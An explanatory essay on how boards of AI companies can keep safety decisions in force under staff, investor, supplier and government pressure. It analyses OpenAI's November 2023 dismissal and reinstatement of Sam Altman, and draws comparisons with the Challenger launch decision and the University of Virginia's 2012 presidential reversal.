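# How Boards Can Make AI Safety Decisions That Hold Under Social and Financial Pressure

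## What does it mean for a safety decision to hold, and who makes such decisions?

A safety decision is a choice by the people in charge of an AI company to give up something valuable, such as revenue, a launch date or a chief executive, to lower the risk that the company's systems cause serious harm. The formal power to make it usually belongs to a board, trust or committee of roughly three to fifteen members. Many safety decisions are uncontested, but others set a handful of directors against employees, investors, business partners or a government, any of whom may want the decision reversed and may be able to make it very hard to keep.

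Four kinds of decision recur in these disputes:

- Removing an executive takes effect at once, and leaves the former executive free to organise a return.
- Halting a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) stops work that few outsiders can see, while the bills for computers keep arriving.
- Withholding a finished model means giving up sales that the finance department can estimate.
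- Refusing a customer turns away a buyer or a particular use, and a powerful buyer may retaliate.

Outsiders can easily confuse a halted training run with a withdrawn model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend its two most powerful models. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that this was hard to tell apart from a voluntary pause, since the models would be unavailable in both cases. A deliberate pause, as the essay defines it, would apply to the next model before its release, rather than to one already released.

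### Holding, and four ways of failing

A decision holds if it stays in force in substance until the pressure has passed or new evidence justifies a change. A board can also hold to a mistake. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people persist with a failing course because they were responsible for choosing it. The definition includes new evidence so that this kind of stubbornness doesn't count as success.

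Suppose a board resolves that the company will not release a certain model until outside testers confirm that it would not seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The decision fails most visibly if the board meets again and votes to release the model untested. Opponents can also leave the resolution in place and replace the directors who passed it with others who never believed in it. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 combined reversal and replacement. Within five days of dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, the directors had agreed to his return, and most of those who had voted against him had agreed to give up their seats.

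Hollowing out a decision is harder to spot. The resolution formally remains in effect, but someone raises the bar for "serious help", or counts a subsidiary's staff as outside testers, until the rule no longer stops anything. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) warn of one such arrangement, in which there is a formal power to stop an AI company but the listed triggers for using it never bind.

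A rule can keep its meaning and still quietly go unenforced. The tests run late, the company keeps its launch date, and nobody raises the matter. Something similar happened in banking. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern for years. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, it never took the strongest step available, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

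Non-enforcement is also hard to measure from outside. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83.3%. Because the scores were based on public disclosures, a low score could mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without disclosing it.

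Any of these failures can be a reversal under pressure, which means that decision-makers undo a decision because others punish or threaten them for it, with no new evidence on its merits. The minutes can look identical when a board revises a decision because of evidence. The board has revised its decision if it releases the model because the outside testers report that it is harmless, but it has given way to pressure if the testers have reported nothing and it releases the model because the largest investor has threatened to pull out.

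In real cases, the same event can put pressure on a board and give it new information, so a director can give in to the pressure and sincerely describe it as learning. A threat by staff to leave is pressure, but it is also evidence of what will happen if the decision stands, and it bears on safety if the safety researchers are among those leaving. A rival's launch of a similar model puts commercial pressure on the board, but it also weakens the case for withholding because the dangerous capability is already on the market.

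Anthropic's own policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether a safety commitment has been revised or hollowed out. According to a critic's account, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company promised in September 2023 to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, then in February 2026 replaced that promise with published goals against which it grades itself. The change could be seen as hollowing out, since a policy of the same name survives without the part that bound the company, or as a revision made in the open. Deciding between these readings requires knowing why the company made the change, as well as what it changed.

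### Who decides

Anthropic, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts every corporation's business under the direction of a board of directors, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders own the stock and generally elect the directors, but the law textbook Open Casebook stresses that they do not run the company, because many people assume they do. The board's powers include hiring and firing the top executives.

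Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, published by the State of Delaware, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, without regard to their personal interests. The duty of care requires them to critically examine the information that matters to a decision. The business judgment rule protects directors who meet both duties. As long as most of them have no conflicting interest, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it later proves unwise. The rule gives a board considerable room to make a costly safety decision, but it does not help the board withstand a staff walkout.

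A conventional company's directors owe their loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and a stockholder may reasonably ask how cancelling a product served either. Some AI companies have therefore become public benefit corporations, a legal form that widens what directors must consider. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned first sale of shares to the public, explains that the company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement allows directors to sacrifice profit but does not specify how much.

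Nonprofit control goes further. A nonprofit has no owners entitled to its profits, and it controls a company if it has the right to choose the company's directors, however much stock it owns. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes an arrangement in which the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the operating company and can replace any of them at any time. The foundation had this power with 26% of the shares when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

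### Formal authority and effective power

The campaign group Not For Private Gain notes in its *November update* on OpenAI's restructuring that the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, but suggests that how OpenAI uses the new structure may matter more than its legal terms. The economists Aghion and Tirole give a precise version of this concern in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over what happens).

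Their model has a principal, for example a board, and an agent, for example the management. Each spends effort learning which of several projects is any good. The board succeeds with probability E and management with probability e. An informed board picks its own favourite project, worth B to it. An uninformed board does better to accept whatever an informed management proposes, because by overruling it might pick something worse. Management's favourite is worth αB to the board on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two sides' interests agree. If g(E) is the cost to the board of informing itself, its expected payoff is

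E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The second term is the rubber stamp. If, for illustration, a board knows enough to judge one question in ten and management knows enough to judge nine in ten, the board's preference settles 10% of cases and management's settles 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither side knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The board can still overrule management in every case. Aghion and Tirole show that overload, urgency and dividing oversight among several superiors all shift real authority to subordinates. A part-time board with a weekend to judge a technical safety question faces at least overload and urgency.

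A board can also lose authority after it makes a decision. Aghion and Tirole quote the social scientist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1951 that workers accept a boss's authority only within a range of actions, their "area of acceptance". Aghion and Tirole's basic model doesn't need to account for quitting, because no choice the board makes leaves management worse off than doing nothing. They add that the model would naturally include quitting if the board's preferred project could impose a substantial loss on management. A safety decision that cuts the value of employees' shares fits that variant and leads to an exit threat, in which employees threaten to leave unless the board changes its decision.

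Written rules show only the formal side. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or pauses. Only three provided for oversight by a board-level risk committee, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed. On the practical side, Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact", and would ask a company to point to a case where someone exercised or tested that power under independent observation, or to admit that there is none.

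### How pressure reaches a board

Employees come first, because many of them own part of the company. While its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, staff who want cash depend largely on tender offers, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy employees' shares at a set price. *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. A sale of $6.6 billion in October 2025 had valued it at $500 billion. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026. A board decision that delays such a sale or frightens the buyers costs each employee an amount of money that they can calculate.

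Investors outside the board cannot order it to release a model, but they can sell their shares, stay out of the next funding round, or pay less for the stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount Anthropic's stock because of its public benefit status. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised buyers to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit earnings from the most capable models.

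Suppliers of computing power hold contracts that remain in force even if a company pauses training. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's commitments to cloud providers at a minimum of $475 billion, and at as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Anthropic owes much of this regardless of how much its customers use. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports from the same filing that failure to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and endanger access to the computers. Suppliers can also be shareholders. Anthropic has a separate class of mostly non-voting stock, held primarily by what it calls strategic business partners.

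Customers can leave much more easily. Kahn reported that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If a board withholds a better model while a competitor sells one, revenue could fall quickly.

Governments can both buy from AI companies and punish them. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully,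 that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Rivals can put pressure on a board simply by continuing their own work. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not its competitors', and they want every AI company to say publicly whether its power to stop would hold if competitors continued. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws a discouraging answer from Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

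Directors' careers and friendships can also influence their decisions. They may have worked with the executive they are judging, and may hope to work again with the investors who are calling them. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its chief executive sat on the foundation's board with the directors who oversaw him. The duty of loyalty forbids directors from putting any personal motive ahead of the corporation, but a court would have little evidence that a director wanted to stay on good terms with a colleague.

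### Why the question is live in December 2026

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose essay had started the exchange, qualified his support by saying that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. In the prospectus it filed six weeks later, Anthropic told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the computing power it had already ordered.

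## Why did the OpenAI board's 2023 decision collapse within five days?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By November 2023 its nonprofit board had six members and controlled a company that investors were about to value at $86 billion. Two of the six, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also ran the company, as chief executive and president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

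Much of the evidence about what happened among them comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified in October 2025 and again at the trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026. Jurors also watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer. All were recalling events some time after they happened, and some had a stake in how the company fared. Sutskever put the value of his OpenAI shares at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

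### From the signing to the return

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reported in The Verge's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday and gave its reason in one sentence, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. In the same announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job. He resigned that day. SiliconANGLE (2023) listed three further departures: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Szymon Sidor, a senior researcher, and Aleksander Madry, whose team evaluated potential risks from AI. Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, had no chance to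 object. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he did not know about the dismissal beforehand and that a director should have called him, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

OpenAI's executives then told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would betray its mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company fail would be consistent with the mission. Fortune (2023) reported that a lawyer told her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. Nadella and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. The directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, said Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks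 ended almost immediately.

On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Soon afterwards Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them.

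The staff letter came out on Monday 20 November. Its signatories said they might resign and join the Microsoft unit, and would do so imminently unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of roughly 770. The count had reached 738 by 5:10 p.m. New York time, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023), and 747 by the end of the day. Sutskever signed the letter, and had posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

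On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his and served on a new three-person board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

### The directors still had the votes

Sutskever's vote had been essential to removing Altman, so his change of sides can at first look like the moment the decision collapsed. If Altman and Brockman had voted to keep Altman, as one would expect, all four other members would have had to vote for removal, because a three-three tie would have left him in place. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it infeasible until several departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

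By Monday, Altman and Brockman were off the board, and three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal. Sutskever, the fourth, had signed the letter, so Altman's supporters needed two more directors for a majority. A rule requiring extra votes for a reversal would not have blocked them, because they did not yet have even an ordinary majority. On Monday night, the directors were still prepared to find out whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

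The three directors may have been more willing to compromise than that suggests. Text messages that lawyers produced at the trial show Altman telling Murati on Sunday that D'Angelo was looking for a mix of directors everyone could accept. Altman also asked her why the board had been saying all weekend that it wanted him back. Sutskever eventually voted to reinstate him, but by then the directors were approving a deal that had already been negotiated.

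The terms of that bargain suggest that the directors still had some leverage. The staff had demanded that all four resign, but D'Angelo stayed. The staff had also suggested Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd as new directors, but only Taylor joined. Neither Altman nor Brockman had a seat on the new board at first, and the new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. In the messages that OpenAI published on his return, Altman thanked Shear, whom the directors had chosen to replace Murati as interim chief, for a key role in reaching the agreement under which three of them left. The directors had always had the formal authority to keep Altman out, but they had lost real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, over a company whose staff, executives and largest investor were all preparing to carry on without them.

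### How a staff letter reaches 747 signatures

An employee who resigns alone in protest loses a job without changing anything, but seven hundred resigning together can empty the company. Economists call this a coordination problem, because each person's best choice depends on what the others will do.

Take one employee who is deciding whether to sign. Let *p* be the probability, in that employee's estimation, that the letter will attract enough names to force the board out. Signing a letter that succeeds brings a gain *G*, mainly better standing with colleagues and with the returning chief executive. Signing one that fails brings a loss *L*, because the signatory has publicly called the directors incompetent and must now either leave or go on working for them. Staying silent brings neither. Signing is worthwhile when

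p·G > (1 − p)·L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

Suppose that G is 2 and L is 6. The employee signs only if the letter's chance of success is above 6/8, or 75%. If another company then promises everyone a job, a failed letter would hurt the employee much less. If L falls to 1, the employee signs if the chance of success is above 1/3, or about 33%.

If all 770 employees were alike, and each treated the proportion of colleagues likely to sign as the letter's chance of success, the job offer would lower the number of signatures each needed to expect before signing from 578 to 257. With or without the offer, nobody signs if everyone expects silence, and everybody signs if everyone expects the others to. The offer makes it much easier to move employees out of silence, though silence remains a possible outcome.

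Employees differ in how many colleagues must sign a letter before they will, and small changes in those numbers can decide whether it spreads. Suppose the numbers at a company of ten are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first two people sign, but the letter stops there because the next two are each waiting for three names. Now suppose a job guarantee lowers every number above zero by one, without changing anyone's opinion of the board. The numbers become 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Two people sign immediately, the two waiting for two names follow, and the remaining six then sign in turn.

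OpenAI's staff had several reasons to raise their estimate of *p* before they saw the letter. The Friday resignations revealed who would act alone. On Sunday night dozens of employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so everyone could count supporters. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever's signature showed that the board had split. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at the company was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be no OpenAI left to govern (Associated Press, 2023). Late in the day, staying silent probably had a downside too, since a missing name is easy to notice on a list of 700 in a company of 770.

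No one can tell from the model how many signatories would have signed without the guarantee. The first people to resign did so before Microsoft had offered anything, and many of their colleagues may have wanted Altman back just as strongly. But the model is a reason not to assume that the 97% of staff who signed all agreed with every line of the letter, or that all 747 of them would have left. The board never tested the threat, and Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

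Microsoft's offer also limited what the directors could achieve by holding out. Toner's argument that the company's failure might serve its mission makes most sense if failure would stop or slow the development of advanced AI. After the offer, Altman would probably have continued that work at Microsoft, leading much the same staff without oversight from a nonprofit board. Nadella had said that the new unit would set "a new pace for innovation", and he testified that he had wanted to keep the group together and out of the hands of Google or Musk.

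### Weighing the explanations

Participants and observers have blamed the collapse on at least six weaknesses in the board's position. The interim CEO's refusal to defend the decision seems to have done the most direct damage, and several of the other weaknesses mattered largely because they left the directors dependent on her.

The most familiar complaint about the decision is that the board gave the public little explanation for it. Staff wrote in their letter that the directors had never provided written evidence despite many requests. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Even Shear promised to hire an independent investigator. Yet the directors had plenty of material to draw on, including a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern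 of lying. Fuller reasons might have won them time with the staff, but reasons alone may not have saved the decision. Murati texted Altman that the directors had explained all of their reasons to her, and she kept working for his return.

The directors may have had good cause to keep the memo private, because its evidence was narrow. Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to the other executives whose experiences it described. Asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo covered a dispute about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever conceded that he knew of the dispute only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

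None of this makes the allegations false. The outside directors had grievances of their own. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Murati also repeated her criticisms under oath, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. But the board's case depended on two insiders, and by Monday both had signed a letter calling for the board to resign. The directors had no independent investigator's report to rely on instead.

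Secrecy probably helped the directors take the decision but made it harder to keep. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". According to Gizmodo, Toner has said that the board told nobody except its legal team, for much the same reason. Their caution may have been justified, since Altman and Brockman held two of the six votes and one defection among the other four directors would have ended the attempt. But the directors had not consulted any major investor and had no permanent successor ready. They had apparently not secured a promise of public support from Murati, who was both their main source and their chosen interim replacement. They began looking for allies only on Friday afternoon, at about the time their opponents began organising.

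The board had taken Murati's support for granted. In their announcement the directors called her "exceptionally qualified" and expressed the utmost confidence in her. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how things would go and did not want to serve unless the board could first legitimise the decision. Murati did not realise, Toner said, that she was the person who could do that. Starting on Sunday evening, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours about his possible return. She also told Nadella that she would not put her name to something, apparently the board's Sunday statement defending its decision.

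Murati's account is different. She testified that her complaints were entirely about management, that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". By that account, she never changed sides, since criticising a chief executive isn't the same as wanting him dismissed. The directors seem to have missed this difference, or at least not to have asked her about it plainly enough. Once she opposed them, they had no good option, because she would rehire Altman if they kept her, and when they replaced her, staff added that to their grievances.

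Employees had an immediate financial stake in the outcome. Thrive Capital was about to lead an offer to buy their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. It had not yet sent the money, and without Altman the sale was in doubt. Private trading in OpenAI's shares, at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion, stopped on the day he was dismissed. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, which the South China Morning Post thought was meant to put pressure on the board. The reporter Keach Hagey said on the podcast *Artificial* (2024) that the staff "were all about to become very rich", but also that Altman inspired them and that they believed in the product.

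Under the coordination model, the share sale better explains why staff wanted Altman back than why each of them took the risk of signing, because a rescued sale would have enriched employees who stayed silent as much as those who signed. The sale also gave staff a financial reason not to carry out their threat. If most of them had moved to Microsoft, their OpenAI shares would have lost much of their value, unless Microsoft compensated them. A board with more time might have used that risk to find out how many people really meant to leave.

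Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters, and at the trial he also criticised its legal advice. Nadella called it "amateur city". Both men had reasons to find fault with the board, since Sutskever had abandoned its decision and Nadella had spent the weekend trying to undo it. Still, there is good evidence that the board made at least one beginner's mistake, which was failing to anticipate the reaction. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The law firm WilmerHale's later review found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. If they had expected a revolt, they would have had every reason to settle Murati's position before they signed. Inexperience therefore probably led to the other causes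 of the collapse, rather than being a separate cause.

### Was it a safety decision at all?

WilmerHale's findings are the main reason to doubt that the board dismissed Altman over safety. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for a committee of the new board. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters the same thing, according to OODA Loop (2024).

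OpenAI published only that summary. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that she was most troubled that the investigators had not told the public what really happened.

The directors also describe a loss of trust, but they connect it to safety. Toner testified that "a phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,'" which concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure could work only if management kept the board informed. She doubted that the board was exercising meaningful oversight when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Part-time directors learn about a dangerous product mostly from the people who run the company, so if they cannot believe the chief executive, they cannot tell whether a model has passed its safety review.

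Futurism reported that Murati testified Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. The news report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that preceded the dismissal. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level or better AI that OpenAI was founded to build).

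WilmerHale and the directors can both be right if the directors dismissed Altman because they did not trust him with later safety decisions, rather than because a particular product was dangerous. In that case, the dismissal is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board withheld a model after alarming test results. Such a board could show its staff the results, and its safety researchers might support it. OpenAI's directors had nothing comparable to show, and Madry, whose job was to evaluate AI risks, was among the first to resign after the dismissal.

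### Was the reversal right?

Many of those involved think reinstating Altman was right. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. Altman testified that he was not trying to deceive the board. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that Sutskever still defends his reasons for wanting Altman gone, but said he signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed and called the move a "Hail Mary". If the realistic alternative was Altman and most of the staff moving to Microsoft, reinstatement at least left a nonprofit board in charge of them. Taylor testified in 2026 that Altman had been forthright with him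 and the other directors.

Other testimony suggests the opposite. Murati said that the problems with Altman persisted after his return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She also testified that the company was closing her team by the end of 2024. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

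The board may have been right to reinstate Altman, but it did so under pressure. The directors learned a great deal from the staff letter, the investors' threats and Microsoft's offer about the damage that firing him would do, and something about whether it could achieve its purpose. None of these contained new evidence about whether he had been honest with the board. The new directors hired WilmerHale to investigate that question, but only on 8 December, seventeen days after the board had agreed to take him back.

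## What do other boards and officials under attack show?

Boards and officials outside the AI industry have also faced organised demands to undo unpopular decisions. Five of these decisions are unusually well documented. A rocket contractor's advice against a launch lasted about two hours, a university board's removal of its president 16 days, and a supermarket board's dismissal of its chief executive about two months. But a drug reviewer in Washington kept a sedative off the American market for more than a year, and the US central bank kept fighting inflation through two recessions.

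### Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against burning gas. On 27 January 1986, the day before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Rubber hardens in the cold and seals more slowly. In a conference call that evening, the engineers advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

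The engineers had a specific limit and about 14 charts, and they had spent an afternoon preparing. On the 53°F flight a year earlier, hot gas had got past the main seals and left soot that Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, described as jet black. But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't.

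George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and said that evening that such a rule might ground the shuttle until April. But Hardy also said he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, as long as it stood by that advice.

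Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs, until they saw that no one was listening. Mason then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

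Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. He said the managers had focused on test results that hadn't come across clearly before, in which seals held even after engineers had cut large pieces out of them. But Thiokol already had those results, and they concerned damaged seals rather than cold ones. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". A commentary from the Online Ethics Center suggests that the managers feared losing Thiokol's status as the only supplier of the boosters.

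Lund gave the commission a different explanation. He said Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not. He did not notice that the burden of proof had switched until several days later.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 book on the launch decision is discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, argues that engineers and managers at both organisations had spent years explaining each new instance of seal damage as an acceptable risk, until the damage seemed normal. On the night itself, in her account, they followed their usual rules, which required more numerical evidence than the engineers had. She rejects the idea that the managers suddenly gave in.

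Much of the Rogers Commission's own evidence fits Vaughan's reading. Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction on the seals six times in a row. He could also point to two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. The commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol had first overlooked the joint's design fault, then failed to correct it, and finally accepted it as a normal risk of flying. Lund's testimony fits Vaughan's reading less well, since he and at least one of the engineers thought that NASA had applied an unfamiliar standard that evening. Established norms probably made the engineers' case look weak, and the customer's displeasure then made it easier to drop. If so, a company that repeatedly waives its own safety limits may lose much of its ability to refuse a launch long before anyone applies pressure.

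The argument also never reached the officials with the final say. Mulloy thought his level of management had resolved it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree advice. Thiokol's managers had faced their customer on a private call, and no one on the call had both the power to delay the launch and less at stake in the schedule.

### The University of Virginia's president

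The Washington Times (2012) reported that the University of Virginia's governing board forced the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign on 10 June 2012 without a formal vote. Professors asked why, and four days later the head of the board, Rector Helen Dragas, replied that board policy was to keep such disagreements confidential, according to Virginia Magazine's *Timeline Teresa Sullivan's Resignation and Reinstatement*.

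About two thousand of Sullivan's supporters gathered on Monday 18 June, when she came to address the board. Members who wanted her back had eight votes at one point that evening, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Cavalier Daily's *Board of Visitors will return to Rotunda to reexamine Sullivan's employment* (2012). But at 2:30 the next morning the board voted 12 to 1 to make a dean, Carl Zeithaml, interim president.

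That result made support for the decision look much firmer than it was. The Hook's *'Resign!' Students shout at Dragas after BOV picks interim prez* reported that Hunter Craig, evidently one of the twelve, told a local newspaper he had come hoping to vote for Sullivan, "but there was not a majority". At least one member had therefore voted with the side he expected to win. OpenAI's employees faced the same kind of coordination problem with their letter, and support built this way can disappear just as quickly.

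The board's position collapsed within a week. The vice rector, Mark Kington, who had helped remove Sullivan, resigned on 19 June. Two days later, ten deans asked for her return. The Hook's *Zeithaml suspends presidency* reports that on 22 June Zeithaml broke off negotiations over the interim job and returned to his previous post until the board settled the matter. The board had lost its replacement for Sullivan, as OpenAI's directors would lose Murati eleven years later. Three board members called a new meeting, and the governor asked the board to end the uncertainty.

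On 26 June, in a 25-minute meeting, all 15 voting members, including Dragas, voted to reinstate Sullivan. *Minutes of the Special Meeting of the Full Board of Visitors*, by the board's secretary (Harris, 2012), records apologies for the process and concern about the damage to the university, but no new evidence about Sullivan's performance. The board reversed itself under pressure, although it may well have been right to.

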